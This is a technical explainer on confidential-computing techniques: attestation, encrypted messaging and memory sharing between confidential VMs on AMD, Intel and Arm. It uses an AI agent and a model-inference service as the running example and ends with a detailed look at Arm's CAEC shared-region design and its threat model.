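In CAEC, each owner attests the other's realm. The first company sends a challenge to B, checks the token and passes B's identifier to A over the encrypted connection it already has with its own machine. The second company does the same with A and informs B. The owners keep the list of acceptable software and can change it without rebuilding their machines. However, each owner must have a verifier running and be able to reach the other company's machine whenever a machine restarts. If n companies each contribute one machine and all of them share, they need n(n − 1) checks, or 90 for ten machines.

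With a shared verification service, each machine needs to be checked only once. The service examines the machine's report and issues a signed statement that the other machines accept, so A and B need only the service's public key and a list of acceptable results. Microsoft runs such a service for its cloud's CVMs. Mao and colleagues object to relying on the cloud provider for this, because CVMs exist so that customers need not trust the provider. The objection is strong for A and B, since a dishonest service could approve a machine that spies, and neither company would see the underlying report. Using an independent operator helps, as does running the service in a CVM that both companies can attest for themselves. The companies then have to trust one more piece of software, but they can examine that software.

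The machines could also check each other directly, without an outside verifier. Intel offers the most support for this. Its TDX Module can produce a report with an authentication code that depends on a secret held in the processor. Version 1.5 added TDG.MR.VERIFYREPORT, a function that lets one trust domain check whether a report came from a trust domain on the same computer. This requires no certificates, but the trust domain must still decide whether the measurement in the report is acceptable.

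SEV-SNP has no equivalent shortcut. A guest can verify another guest's signed report, but it does so as a remote customer would, using AMD's certificates. It can carry these in its image or get them through the untrusted host, which can withhold them but can't forge them. A realm on Arm could likewise verify another realm's token with ordinary software. Abdollahi and colleagues leave local attestation between realms to future work. They suggest it would be faster and would help when an owner has no secure channel to the other company's realm.

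For the two inference services, attestation by the owners is the simplest choice, because both companies already run verifiers for their own machines and share memory for long periods. Direct attestation suits machines that start and stop every few minutes, but it moves the list of acceptable software into the machines, which creates a new difficulty.

### When each image must contain the other's measurement

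If A is to check B without help, A has to know B's expected measurement. The obvious place for it is A's image, where the host can't change it unnoticed. B's image needs A's measurement for the same reason. Writing H for the hash function, the two measurements are:

- m_A = H(A's code, m_B)
- m_B = H(B's code, m_A)

The developer can't compute m_A without m_B, or m_B without m_A. Guessing doesn't help because any change to one value changes the other unpredictably, so finding a matching pair with a 384-bit hash would take on the order of 2^384 attempts.

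One solution is to put a signer's public key in both images instead of the measurements. Each machine then accepts any software whose measurement the signer has approved. This makes updates easy, but whoever controls the signing key can approve any software. The machines will also accept an old approved version with a known bug until somebody revokes it. Two companies that don't trust each other would have to agree on who holds the key, or require a signature from both.

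Chen and Zhang's *MAGE* (2022) solved the problem without a signer for enclaves on SGX, Intel's older confidential computing technology. An SGX measurement is a hash that the processor computes piece by piece as it loads the enclave. MAGE reserves a block at the end of every enclave. The developer first hashes each enclave up to that block and saves the unfinished result. These results depend only on the code before the block, so they avoid a circular dependency. The developer then writes the same complete list of results into every enclave's block.

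To compute another enclave's final measurement, an enclave takes the other's unfinished hash from the list and continues it over the common block, which it has in its own memory. If s_A and s_B are the unfinished hashes of A and B, and L is the list (s_A, s_B), then continuing s_A over L gives the final measurement m_A, and continuing s_B over L gives m_B. A and B both have L, so each can compute both measurements.

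AMD, Intel and Arm also build a CVM's measurement in steps, so the method should work there too if the launch software can add the common block last. The drawback for A and B is that when either company updates its program, the list changes, which changes both measurements. The other company then has to rebuild and restart its machine too, although independent updates were one of the reasons for having separate machines.

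Measuring the policy separately from the images avoids this. The companies write one document that lists the accepted measurements of both images. Neither image contains the document, so there is no circular dependency. At launch, the host puts the document's hash in a separate field of the signed report, which AMD calls HOST_DATA and Intel calls MRCONFIGID. Arm's Realm Personalization Value could serve the same purpose. After A starts, it receives the document and checks that the document's hash matches the one in A's own report. It then checks that B's measurement is on the list and that B's report contains the same hash.

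The host supplies the field but gains nothing by falsifying it, because a wrong hash makes the check fail. The code in both images has to perform these checks, and the companies have to examine that code before they put its measurement on the list. An update to B's program now changes the document but not A's image. Because the field is fixed at launch, A may still have to restart unless the companies keep the list with a verifier outside the machines, as in CAEC.

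### What a valid report leaves open

Even if A and B have done all of this correctly, attestation shows only that each one started with approved software on an approved platform. That software may still have bugs. Asad and colleagues give the example of a bug in the guest's kernel that an attacker can exploit by sending malicious input through a legitimate channel. Attestation doesn't prevent this attack, and it can even make the other company less careful about input from a machine it has approved.

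The software may also change after launch. AMD's secure processor measures a guest only when it starts, so a report requested an hour later contains the same measurement, even if an intruder has since taken over the guest. Repeating the check can still reveal that the original machine has gone, if the evidence identifies the instance. Intel and Arm provide registers in which a guest can record further measurements while it runs. A guest can also use a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in many computers. Each stage of startup, from the firmware through the kernel to the applications, measures the next before running it, and the virtual TPM stores the results. These records are useful if the measuring software has not been compromised. They can show that B loaded a particular program, but usually not that an attacker later altered it in memory.

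The attestation report also doesn't cover where the data goes next, so B may have exactly the expected image and still leak A's data. Al Sadi and colleagues attribute this gap to current attestation covering a machine's initial code and configuration but not its communication channels. Their system, MICA, adds rules for those channels and attests a whole group of connected machines together with the rules. Without something similar, A's owner has to read B's code to find out what it does with the data.

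## Sharing data on the hardware sold today

Once the agent's machine and the model's machine have attested each other, their owners can share data in two ways on the AMD and Intel servers available to rent today. The machines can stay separate and exchange encrypted messages through host-visible memory. Or the owners can move both programs into one CVM, where a single key protects all the memory and a layer of trusted software controls which program can use each page.

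Encrypted messages work well for companies that don't want to depend on common software, and for data that are small or change constantly, such as prompts and answers. Programs that work on the same large data in place, such as model weights, are better suited to a common CVM, provided their owners can agree on the software that keeps the programs apart.

### Sending one prompt through host-visible memory

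The hypervisor first has to give both machines access to the same region of ordinary memory. QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines on many Linux hosts, does this with a feature called ivshmem. It presents the region to each machine as a virtual PCI device, with a "doorbell" that one machine can use to interrupt the other.

*Secure IVSHMEM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added authentication and access control to this feature, and round trips took at most 5% longer. The design is meant for systems such as cars, where the virtual machines trust the hypervisor. It doesn't suit CVMs, because the hypervisor issues the certificates that the machines use to identify each other and could issue one to a malicious machine.

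Two CVMs can rely on their attested handshake instead. It gives them a shared secret, from which they derive two keys, one for prompts and one for answers. The agent's machine can then send a prompt like this:

1. The agent's machine gives the prompt the next sequence number, n. The first message has n = 0, the second n = 1, and so on.
2. It encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using n as the nonce, an input that must never repeat under the same key. The cipher outputs the encrypted prompt and a 16-byte tag that depends on the key, the nonce and every byte of the message.
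3. It writes the length, the encrypted prompt and the tag to the host-visible buffer, then rings the doorbell.
4. The model's machine copies the length into private memory and compares it with the largest message it accepts. It then copies that many bytes, and the tag, into private memory.
5. It recomputes the tag from its private copy and the sequence number it expects next. If the tags differ, it rejects the message.
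6. It decrypts the private copy and adds one to the sequence number it expects.

Without the attested handshake, the host could agree on one key with each machine and read everything that passes between them.

Reusing a nonce would let the host compare two messages. AES-GCM generates a stream of pseudorandom bytes from the key and the nonce, and combines it with the text by exclusive or (written ⊕). If prompts p₁ and p₂ get the same stream s, the encrypted messages c₁ and c₂ satisfy:

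c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ s) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, combining the ciphertexts cancels out the keystream, so a host that knows one prompt can work out the other. A repeated nonce also helps an attacker forge tags. Both machines count nonces from zero, so each direction needs its own key. Otherwise the first prompt and the first answer would use the same key and nonce. A machine that restarts begins counting from zero again, so it has to repeat the handshake to get new keys.

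If the receiver ignored the sequence number, the host could deliver an old message again. A repeated prompt would only waste computation, but a repeated request to the gateway might make a payment twice. The receiver can also use the number to detect missing and reordered messages, but it can't tell that the latest message is missing until another one arrives, so the sender needs a time limit for replies.

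Encryption without a tag would hide the prompt but would not protect it from changes. Flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the prompt, so a host that knew the format could alter an amount or an address.

The private copy is the easiest step to forget, because the program works without it as long as the host is honest. If the model's machine checked the tag in the buffer and then decrypted the message from the buffer, the host could replace the message between the two reads. Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) say in *Confidential VMs Explained* that a CVM's device drivers must avoid such double reads and check that every value from outside is within the expected range.

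The length needs the same care. *VIA* (2021) reports a serious bug in Linux, where the code that copied data out of host-visible memory did not check a length that the device controlled. A malicious hypervisor could supply a large value and overflow a buffer in private memory. By picking a buffer near the kernel's record of a network device, it could overwrite that record.

Combining copying with encryption can make a channel faster. *Bifrost* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2023) encrypts data straight from the sender's private memory into the buffer, which saves a copy because encryption writes its output to a new location anyway. It also decrypts straight out of the buffer, using what the paper calls a one-time trusted read to protect against changes by the host. Ordinary cryptographic libraries aren't guaranteed to read each byte only once, so a receiver without such a mechanism should keep the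 separate copy.

If the model streams its answer one word at a time, the host can infer the length of each word from the message sizes, so it is worth padding messages to a few fixed sizes.

### What bounce buffers cost

Most published measurements cover network and disk traffic rather than a direct buffer between two CVMs, but the work involved is similar. Most devices can't access private memory, so the guest's kernel copies all network and disk traffic through a host-visible area called a bounce buffer.

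When one CVM sends data to another over a virtual network, the sender's kernel copies the encrypted data to its bounce buffer, the hypervisor copies it to the receiver's bounce buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, *Confidential Serverless Computing*, 2025). A direct buffer avoids the hypervisor's copy and most of the network software.

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested Memcached, Nginx and Redis, three common server programs. On an AMD server, the programs ran 21–28% slower in a CVM than in an ordinary virtual machine. The team used SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, because SEV-SNP did not yet work with their chosen fast network software. They also simulated TDX on an Intel server. In a detailed test there, the bounce buffer took 19.45% of the processor's time and packet processing took 36.14%. Packet processing took 33.64% in an ordinary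 virtual machine, so only a small part of that time is due to confidential computing.

According to earlier work cited by Al Sadi and colleagues, copying and encryption together take up to half of the processor's cycles. That figure is probably too high for a direct buffer, since Li and colleagues only get above half by including packet processing.

Misono and colleagues had real TDX hardware a year later and sent a sustained stream of data from the host to a guest. Compared with an ordinary guest, throughput was 21% lower with an SEV-SNP guest and 60% lower with a TDX guest. When they turned on bounce buffers in an ordinary virtual machine, without confidential computing, throughput fell by 19% and 57% respectively, so copying explains nearly all of the slowdown.

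The difference between AMD and Intel means less than it seems to, because the two servers' processors were not equally busy. The ordinary virtual machine on the Intel server reached 302 gigabits per second and had almost no processor time to spare, so any extra copying reduced its speed. The one on the AMD server reached only 91 gigabits per second and used about 40% of its processor time.

Small messages are slow for a different reason. An idle guest gives the processor back to the hypervisor, and waking it takes longer if it is a CVM. Misono and colleagues measured 16 to 17 microseconds of extra delay for a message and its reply. When they made the AMD guest check for work continuously instead of sleeping, the round trip became 42 microseconds shorter, which more than made up for the delay. Checking continuously keeps a processor core busy all the time, which is justified if the machine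 handles prompts all day but not if it handles only a few requests an hour.

In October 2026, Sommer and colleagues reported similar losses for storage. With Linux's standard software, a CVM reached at most 90% of an ordinary virtual machine's write speed and 77% of its read speed. Their own storage system also encrypted everything but did much better. It encrypts each chunk into the host-visible buffer while the drive is still transferring the previous ones. For large objects, a single core came within about 1% of the drive's raw speed when writing, and within 1–19% when reading. The same overlap should work between two CVMs that send each other long messages, although these results are for a drive.

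### Encryption time for a prompt and for a model

Sommer and colleagues also measured how fast ciphers run inside an SEV-SNP machine. Using the OpenSSL library, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key encrypted 4 KB blocks at 4.22 GB per second, only slightly slower than the 4.38 GB per second on the host. For the calculations below, I assume decryption is equally fast.

A long prompt might take up 4 KB:

4,096 bytes ÷ 4.22 billion bytes per second ≈ 0.97 microseconds

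The agent's machine takes about one microsecond to encrypt it, and the model's machine takes about another to decrypt it. The total is far less than the 16 microseconds of extra delay that Misono and colleagues measured, and negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 16 GB:

16 GB ÷ 4.22 GB per second ≈ 3.8 seconds

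If the receiver decrypts each chunk while the sender encrypts the next, the whole transfer takes a little over 3.8 seconds, plus the time for copying. A newer cipher, AEGIS-128X4, reached 26.38 GB per second in the same tests, which would cut the encryption time to about 0.6 seconds.

A four-second delay hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks. The second copy is a bigger problem because it brings memory use to 32 GB.

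Encryption adds the most overhead when large amounts of data keep changing. A steady stream of 1 GB per second would use about 24% of the measured AES-GCM capacity at each end.

### Dividing one CVM into compartments

If the agent and the model run in one CVM, the processor treats them as a single guest with one ASID, one key and one owner for all their pages. Both can use the same private page without encrypting or copying anything. It is harder to prevent each from accessing the rest of the other's memory.

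AMD divides a guest into four virtual machine privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. A small program at VMPL0, called a monitor, sets the other levels' rights in the Reverse Map Table. It could let the agent's level write to a page and the model's level only read it.

The agent, the model and the gateway would fill the three levels below the monitor, leaving none for the second inference service. The levels are also ranked. Sabanic and colleagues note that a higher level can change the permissions of a lower one, so the companies would have to agree on the order of their programs.

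Intel added its equivalent, TD partitioning, in TDX 1.5. It lets a trust domain contain a small hypervisor that controls up to three nested virtual machines. The agent, the model and the gateway would each get a nested machine. This fits the example better than AMD's levels do, because none of the three machines is more privileged than another.

Arm calls its version planes and introduces them in a later release of the Realm Management Monitor specification. Plane 0 controls which of the realm's pages the other planes can use.

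| Feature | Layer that everyone must trust | Room for other programs |
|---|---|---|
| AMD privilege levels | The monitor at VMPL0 | Three levels, ranked |
| Intel TD partitioning | The hypervisor inside the trust domain | Up to three nested machines |
| Arm planes | Plane 0 | Depends on the processor and firmware |

The most privileged layer can read everything in the CVM, so every company has to trust it fully. AMD's standard for software at VMPL0, the Secure VM Service Module, is designed to provide services such as a virtual TPM and live migration, not to act as a monitor that separates several companies' programs. Al Sadi and colleagues looked at three existing systems that use a monitor and found that each enforces a fixed policy for one trust arrangement.

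Attestation also becomes more complicated. The monitor usually loads the companies' programs after launch, so it has to measure each program and report the result itself. A company would check the processor's report to verify the monitor, then rely on the monitor's report for the other programs.

### Fitting in more than three programs

A monitor can create more compartments than the processor has privilege levels. Veil's monitor uses AMD's privilege levels to set up any number of protected areas (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023). Programs slowed down by 2–64% when they used its protected services.

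Hacher, by Sabanic and colleagues, runs many short cloud functions inside one SEV-SNP machine. Its monitor runs at VMPL0, and the guest operating system runs at VMPL2, where it can't read the functions' memory. The functions all run at one level, and the monitor separates them with page tables, the mechanism that ordinarily keeps programs apart.

One function passes data to another like this:

1. The first function asks the monitor for a data object.
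2. The monitor sets aside memory for the object and changes the first function's page tables so that it can write there.
3. The second function asks for the object.
4. The monitor maps the same memory into the second function's page tables with permission to read.

The data stay in private memory throughout, and neither function encrypts anything. Communication was 1.4 to 27 times faster than between separate CVMs. Unlike the figures for Arm's prototypes, these come from a processor that customers can buy. However, Sabanic and colleagues compared their system with the complete network path, including bounce buffers and the network software, so the gain over a well-built direct buffer would be smaller.

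Hacher also avoids the limit on the number of CVMs, which was about 500 on the team's server. It reduces the trusted code from 4.8 million lines for a normal SEV-SNP guest to 1.1 million, mostly because customers no longer have to trust the guest operating system. That is still far too much code for one company to read before trusting it with another company's data.

Sabanic and colleagues' threat model also excludes functions that leak data on purpose. This gap matters for the agent and the model because the monitor can stop a function from reading its neighbor's memory, but isn't designed to stop it from passing on data that it received legitimately.

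### Two virtual machines with one AMD key

With privilege levels, the host still sees one virtual machine. AMD's processors have also supported ways to run two virtual machines under one key, each with its own processors and its own records on the host. None of these methods limits sharing to the pages that the owners choose.

AMD's interface for the original version of SEV officially supported sharing memory between guests. The hypervisor could launch a new guest with an existing guest's key, unless the owner had set the "no key sharing" bit (NOKS, bit 1) in the existing guest's policy. Original SEV had no Reverse Map Table, so the hypervisor could let both guests read a page just by mapping it into both. But the key covered all of their memory, so the hypervisor could have shared any other page the same way.

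SEV-SNP's guest policy has no such bit, and its launch command has no field for another guest's key, so AMD seems to have dropped the option. Going back to original SEV for it makes no sense. Misono and colleagues list a series of attacks on that version, including ones that extracted data and injected code.

Linux gained a different method in 2021, when a patch to KVM, its built-in hypervisor, let the host copy one guest's encryption identity to a second virtual machine, called a mirror (Tempelman, 2021). Google wanted this for live migration, which moves a running guest to another computer. AMD's secure processor can export a guest's memory, but Tempelman writes that it was far too slow. A helper program in a mirror can read the memory with the guest's own key and send it much faster.

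The mirror has its own interrupt controller and processor settings, so it can't accidentally disturb the main guest. It can also have a slightly different view of memory, but it is otherwise more like an extra processor of the same guest than a second machine. Tempelman's security argument depends on this similarity. All the memory still belongs to the main guest, which the owner attested at launch, and a malicious host could have achieved the same effect by attaching another virtual processor to that guest.

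That argument worked for original SEV, where the host could set a guest's registers. SEV-ES and SEV-SNP encrypt the registers, so the host can't simply start another processor at an address of its choice. The 2021 patch supported neither version, because it had no way to give the mirror a set of attested registers.

Gonda (2021) added mirrors for SEV-ES in another *KVM* patch a few months later. The host has to add the mirror's registers before the main guest finishes launching, so nobody can add a mirror to an SEV-ES guest that is already running. The secure processor then encrypts the registers with the guest's key and includes them in the guest's measurement, which lets the owner see that the guest has a mirror.

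Developers considered wider uses for the *KVM* patch. In a review, Christopherson (2021) guessed that Enarx, a project for running applications in protected environments, could use the patch to run several workloads under one ASID. Christopherson wrote in a later message that TDX can't share encryption contexts, so there is no Intel equivalent.

Five years later, in June 2026, Patra proposed in a *KVM* patch that KVM explicitly refuse to mirror SEV-SNP guests or move them from one virtual machine to another on the same host. According to a comment in the third version of the patch, such moves first need code to transfer additional state. Lendacky approved the code of the second version in a reply on the *KVM* mailing list. The change prevents mistakes by honest hosts but doesn't protect customers from a dishonest host, which can run any version of KVM.

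### The TEEMATE experiment

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TEEMATE*, changed KVM and got two contexts to use the same SEV-SNP pages. Their paper is mainly about Intel's SGX. They noticed that an SGX enclave doesn't have to belong to the process that created it, so several containers can share one. Short cloud functions started 4.5 to 7 times faster when they shared an enclave than when each had its own.

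They then tried the idea on SEV-SNP, where the second context has to match both the ASID and the guest physical address in the page's Reverse Map Table entry. Each time a virtual machine returned control to the host, the modified KVM replaced two of its settings with those of the machine that owned the pages:

- the ASID, so that the processor would use the owner's key and pass the ownership check;
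- the pointer to the nested page tables, so that every page would appear at the guest address recorded for it.

Lee and colleagues report that this worked. They give no speed or memory figures for SEV-SNP, and their short description doesn't explain how they handled the saved registers, which also belong to one guest and its key. Building a product on this method would therefore be premature.

In effect, the second context becomes part of the first machine, and this does not break SEV-SNP's protection. Lee and colleagues argue that entering a protected environment from a different process gives the host no new power, because the host could always change everything about a process except its protected memory. The code inside has to make its own security decisions and distrust whatever comes from outside.

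That is also why the method doesn't help the two inference services. To read page X, company B's machine would have to switch to A's ASID and page tables. It would then be able to read all of A's memory, including the prompts of A's customers, and would lose access to its own. B's program would have to run inside A's machine, under rules that A's software enforces.

### What keeps programs apart under one key

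Programs in the same CVM share an encryption key. If the monitor mistakenly maps one program's page into another, the second program reads the data unencrypted, whereas with separate keys it would read noise.

How much this matters depends on what isolation remains. With one program per privilege level, the processor still checks each access against the rights in the Reverse Map Table, so a bug in the agent's operating system doesn't expose the model, though the monitor can still set the wrong rights by mistake. In Hacher, only the monitor's page tables separate functions at the same level. TEEMATE's functions on SGX relied on V8 Isolates, a feature of a JavaScript engine. Lee and colleagues concede that this isolates functions less strongly than giving each its own enclave, and suggest that CVMs could use the guest kernel's page tables instead.

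The cloud provider also treats a shared CVM as having a single owner, so one party has to choose its launch policy, its monitor and when it restarts. If that party is one of the companies, the others need to verify its choices through attestation and accept that updating the monitor interrupts everybody.

### Choosing for the agent, the model and the weights

The agent and the gateway belong to the same company, which could run them in one CVM at different privilege levels. The company picks the monitor, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to trust it. If the monitor is sound, the levels still stop an attacker who takes over the agent from getting into the gateway. But the gateway's traffic is light enough that two CVMs and an encrypted buffer would work too, and I would choose that design unless the number of CVMs was a problem.

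Encrypted messages are clearly better for prompts and answers between the agent and the model. The companies don't trust each other and update their programs at different times, and encryption adds only a few microseconds to each exchange.

The two inference services have the hardest choice, because exchanging encrypted messages wouldn't save them any memory. They could run as two compartments under one monitor and read a single copy of the weights. For a 16 GB model, this would save 16 GB, but both companies would have to give up their independence, which few would accept. For a model of several hundred gigabytes, it might be worth negotiating over a monitor that both can inspect. On today's AMD and Intel servers, if they can't agree on a monitor, each has to keep its own copy of the weights.

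## Sharing protected pages through a firmware change on Arm

On an Arm machine without separate keys, a single check in the RMM keeps company B's virtual machine from reading the weights in page X. The check stops the RMM from mapping a page that already belongs to another realm. CAEC relaxes this check so that two realms can share a page if both have explicitly agreed. Abdollahi and colleagues published the system in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. CAEC needs new firmware and some changes to the host's and guests' software, but no new hardware.

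### Providers, consumers and the Access Policy Table

Every shared region in CAEC has one provider and one or more consumers. The provider is the realm that creates the region from its own private memory. It controls which realms may join, whether each may write or only read, and when their access ends. A consumer is a realm that joins the region. Roles are specific to each region, so a realm can provide one region and consume another.

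The agent and the model could use two regions. The agent's machine would provide one for prompts and the model's machine would provide one for answers, with each region read-only to the other machine. Neither machine could alter the other's messages, but each could still change its own after sending them.

For the weights, A would be the provider and B a read-only consumer. B could not change the weights, but A still could, because the permissions limit only consumers and the weights are in A's own memory. B's owner therefore has to rely on having examined A's software. B can also hash the weights and compare the result with the expected value, but this doesn't detect changes made after B computes the hash.

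The RMM records all this in an Access Policy Table for each realm. The hypervisor supplies the memory for the table when it creates the realm, and after that only the RMM can use that memory. The table has one entry for each region the realm provides or consumes. A consumer's entry contains the region's start address, its size, and the provider's identifier. A provider's entry also lists the consumers and what each may do. The RMM locks a table while changing it, because a realm with several virtual processors could make conflicting requests at the same time.

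Abdollahi and colleagues set no limit on the number of regions, either for one realm or for the whole machine. Elasticlave, the earlier enclave system, relied on a small set of hardware registers, which capped memory partitions at about 16. CAEC instead uses page tables, which can grow.

### How B gets access to the weights

Realms send their requests to the RMM through commands that begin with RSI, and the hypervisor sends its own through commands that begin with RMI. Suppose A has already loaded the weights and both machines are running:

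1. **Create.** A calls RSI_CSM_CREATE with the start address and size of the memory that holds the weights. The RMM checks that the region begins and ends on page boundaries and doesn't overlap any other shared region in A's address space. It adds an entry to A's table, asks the hypervisor to fill any gaps in the region with pages, and gives A an identifier for the region.
2. **Attest.** Each company checks the other's machine and passes the identifier from its attestation token to its own machine.
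3. **Share.** A calls RSI_CSM_SHARE with the region's identifier, B's identifier and the permission "read-only". The RMM validates these and adds B to A's entry. It returns a sharing identifier, which consists of A's identifier, B's identifier and a counter. B still has no access.
4. **Reserve.** B works out the same sharing identifier for itself and calls RSI_CSM_RESERVE with it, adding a start address and a size. The RMM again checks page boundaries and overlaps, then adds an entry to B's table. It tells the hypervisor to take back any pages that B already has in that range.
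5. **Attach.** B calls RSI_CSM_ATTACH with the sharing identifier. The RMM looks for the matching entries in both tables and checks that the sizes are identical. It then walks through A's page tables to find the physical pages, and adds the same pages to B's page tables with read-only permission.

B can now read page X unencrypted, while the hypervisor can't read it at all. The weights can appear at different guest addresses in the two machines because each has its own page tables.

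Neither side can act for the other in this sequence. If A shares the region but B never reserves space for it, B's memory does not change. The attach command fails if B reserves space for a region that A never shared.

Inside each realm, a driver issues the commands and presents the region to ordinary programs as a device file. An inference program can therefore use the weights without dealing with the RMM directly. The realm's operating system decides which programs may open the file, so CAEC's protection applies between virtual machines, not between programs in the same one.

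### What the hypervisor still does

CAEC leaves the management of physical memory to the hypervisor, as Arm's original design does. When A creates a region, the hypervisor checks with the RMM whether each address in it already has a page. If not, the hypervisor transfers a page to the realm world and requests the mapping. For B, it takes back any pages in the reserved range, so that the machine holds only one copy of the data. The hypervisor also supplies the memory for both realms' page tables.

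For a 16 GB model, this is a lot of requests:

16 billion bytes ÷ 4,096 bytes per page ≈ 3.9 million pages

If A has already loaded the weights, the hypervisor needs only one request per page, to find that the page is there. An empty region takes three requests per page, or nearly 12 million in total. The RMM also has to copy 3.9 million mappings when B attaches. A single 2 MB mapping could replace 512 of these, but the procedure that Abdollahi and colleagues describe works in 4 KB steps. The companies do this work when they set up the region and not for each read, so it matters little for weights that stay in place for weeks. Creating a region for one short message would be a poor use of CAEC. Two realms that exchange many messages should create a region once and reuse it.

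The hypervisor can take back any page, even from the middle of a shared region. The RMM wipes the page first and removes it from every realm that shares it. If the hypervisor then supplies a replacement, the RMM maps it into all of those realms, so they never have different pages at the same place in the region. The weights that were on the original page are lost, so B's software should be able to handle this.

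B also depends on A continuing to run. The region is part of A's memory, so if company A restarts its machine for an update, company B's service loses its model. Two companies that share one copy of the weights would have to agree on who provides it and how much notice the provider gives before a restart. A small third machine that only holds the weights would avoid most of these restarts, and both companies could examine its software more easily than each other's.

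### Four attackers

If the hypervisor tries to access page X directly, the Granule Protection Table blocks it because X is a realm page. If it takes the page back, the RMM wipes the page first. It also can't back the region with pages that it can still access, because the RMM accepts only pages that have already moved to the realm world. However, the RMM has to report the region's size and guest addresses so that the hypervisor can allocate memory. The hypervisor can probably work out which realms are sharing by matching sizes and times. If the realms instead exchanged encrypted messages through host-visible memory, the hypervisor could also observe when each message was sent. CAEC prevents this as long as the realms don't use the hypervisor to signal each other.

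A third realm, which the hypervisor or a competitor might start, can call the same commands as any other. Its software doesn't match the measurement that A's owner expects, so A never receives its identifier and never shares anything with it. The third realm can still try to use B's permission. Sharing identifiers follow a fixed format, so it may be able to guess the one for A and B, reserve space under it and try to attach. Both A's table and the third realm's table would then have an entry for that identifier, so the RMM must also confirm that the realm making the request is the consumer named in it. Abdollahi and colleagues state the general rule that both realms must refer to each other by their attested identifiers, and the design is safe if the firmware applies that rule here. This case is worth testing when building or reviewing such firmware.

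The same rule stops a spying realm from tricking B into using a region that A didn't create. B reserves space only under a sharing identifier that begins with A's identifier, and the RMM, which builds these identifiers, puts A's identifier only on regions that A created.

B can't access memory beyond the region A offered, because the size it requests has to match A's and the RMM maps only pages inside that region. B also can't write to pages that A shared as read-only, because the RMM copies A's chosen permission into each mapping. However, the smallest region is one 4 KB page, so if A shares a 100-byte prompt, B can also read the other 3,996 bytes of the page. Those bytes may hold other data, because CAEC lets a realm turn memory it is already using into a shared region. A therefore has to clear the page first or keep everything else off it.

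Finally, B may try to pass its access on to a fourth realm, C. If B attaches A's region and then tries to create a new region over the same addresses with C as its consumer, the RMM rejects the new region because it overlaps an existing one. If B instead creates the region for C first and then tries to reserve the same addresses for A's pages, the overlap check in the reserve command blocks the reservation. Every consumer of A's region therefore has A's permission, and A can identify them from its own records.

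The next version of Arm's CCA complicates this slightly because it lets a realm give a device, such as an accelerator, access to part of its memory. Abdollahi and colleagues found no conflict between that feature and CAEC, but this leaves open whether a consumer could let its own device read a region borrowed from a provider.

These checks do not apply to copies. B can read A's data, copy it to one of its own pages, and share that page with C or open it to the hypervisor. CAEC controls who can use a page, but what happens to the data after B reads it depends on B's software.

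### What revocation can and cannot undo

The provider can end a consumer's access at any time, without the consumer's consent. When A calls RSI_CSM_REVOKE, the RMM removes the pages from B's page tables and deletes B from A's entry. B can't attach again, because the attach command needs both entries. Other consumers of the region keep their access. To end sharing with all consumers, A calls RSI_CSM_DESTROY, which revokes each consumer's access in turn and then deletes the region's entry. A consumer can also end its own access with RSI_CSM_DETACH_AND_FREE, which removes the mapping and frees the addresses the consumer had reserved.

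After the RMM deletes the mapping for page X, B could still read the page through an old translation in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the processor's cache of recent address translations. The RMM therefore flushes the affected translations whenever it changes a mapping. If a flush missed one processor core, B would still have access that neither page table showed, so the flushing code is one of the more important parts to review.

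Revocation stops B from reading or writing the region afterward, but B keeps any weights or prompts it has already copied to its own private memory, along with anything it has computed from a prompt. Revocation gives a single prompt almost no protection, since the model's machine has to read the prompt to process it and may have copied it immediately.

Revocation is more useful when the data keep changing. If the agent's owner learns that the model's software has a serious bug, the agent can revoke access before it writes the next prompt. Revocation also stops a consumer with write permission from altering the region further. But it leaves in place both the provider's data and anything that consumer has already written. A should overwrite the whole region before offering it to a different consumer, or the new consumer may find data meant for the old one.

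The provider can revoke access without waiting for the consumer, so B may lose the weights in the middle of a calculation. Its software has to treat this as a normal event. Between honest partners, it would be less disruptive for the provider to send B a short message requesting that it finish and detach, and to revoke access only if B doesn't respond.

### What the threat model leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues treat the host and all realms as potential attackers, including realms that have agreed to share. They exclude physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through timing or traces in the processor's caches. Excluding side channels matters more for CAEC than for systems that share no memory, because some cache attacks are easier when attacker and victim use the same physical pages.

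They also assume that the hypervisor supplies enough memory and processor time for the realms to keep running. A hypervisor that withholds either can stop the sharing but gains no access to the data.

CAEC also doesn't check the content of shared messages, so the receiving program still has to check their lengths and formats. As with host-visible memory, the program should copy each message into private memory before checking it, here because the sender, rather than the host, could change the message during the check. A realm can send another an interrupt through the hypervisor to announce a new message, but the hypervisor could delay, drop or invent these interrupts, and Abdollahi and colleagues describe the security of such signaling as an open problem. A receiver that treats interrupts only as hints and checks the shared region for messages loses time at worst.

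The design also requires complete trust in the RMM. The prototype adds 1,825 lines to it, an increase of 6%. *Confidential, Attestable, and Efficient Inter-CVM Communication with ArmCCA*, a poster on the system by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, puts the increase at about 4%, which fits an earlier count of 1,062 lines. Either increase is small, but the added code controls which realms may read other realms' memory, and a mistake in it could expose a realm that never shares anything. Arm has used formal methods, which prove properties of a design mathematically, on the original architecture, but no such proof covers CAEC's additions yet. Other customers on the same machine might reasonably refuse the modified firmware, and they can do so because their attestation tokens identify it.

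On chips with Memory Encryption Contexts, A and B would also need a common key for page X. Abdollahi and colleagues propose giving each shared region its own encryption context. A realm's processor can use several contexts at once, so both machines could use the region's key for the shared pages and their own keys for everything else. The prototype is based on firmware for the first version of CCA, so this remains a proposal.

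### How the prototype performed

No commercial chip had CCA when Abdollahi and colleagues built the prototype, so they tested function and speed on different systems.

To test whether CAEC works, they used Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, the simulator that other CCA research relies on, with eight simulated cores and 4 GB of memory. The simulator includes the Granule Protection Table and follows Arm's specification, but its timing can't be used to measure performance. The realms created a region, ran a language model from it and closed it without errors or stalls. This is good evidence that CAEC works on hardware that follows the specification, but weaker evidence for the security argument, because the test used the commands in their intended order and included none of the four attackers.

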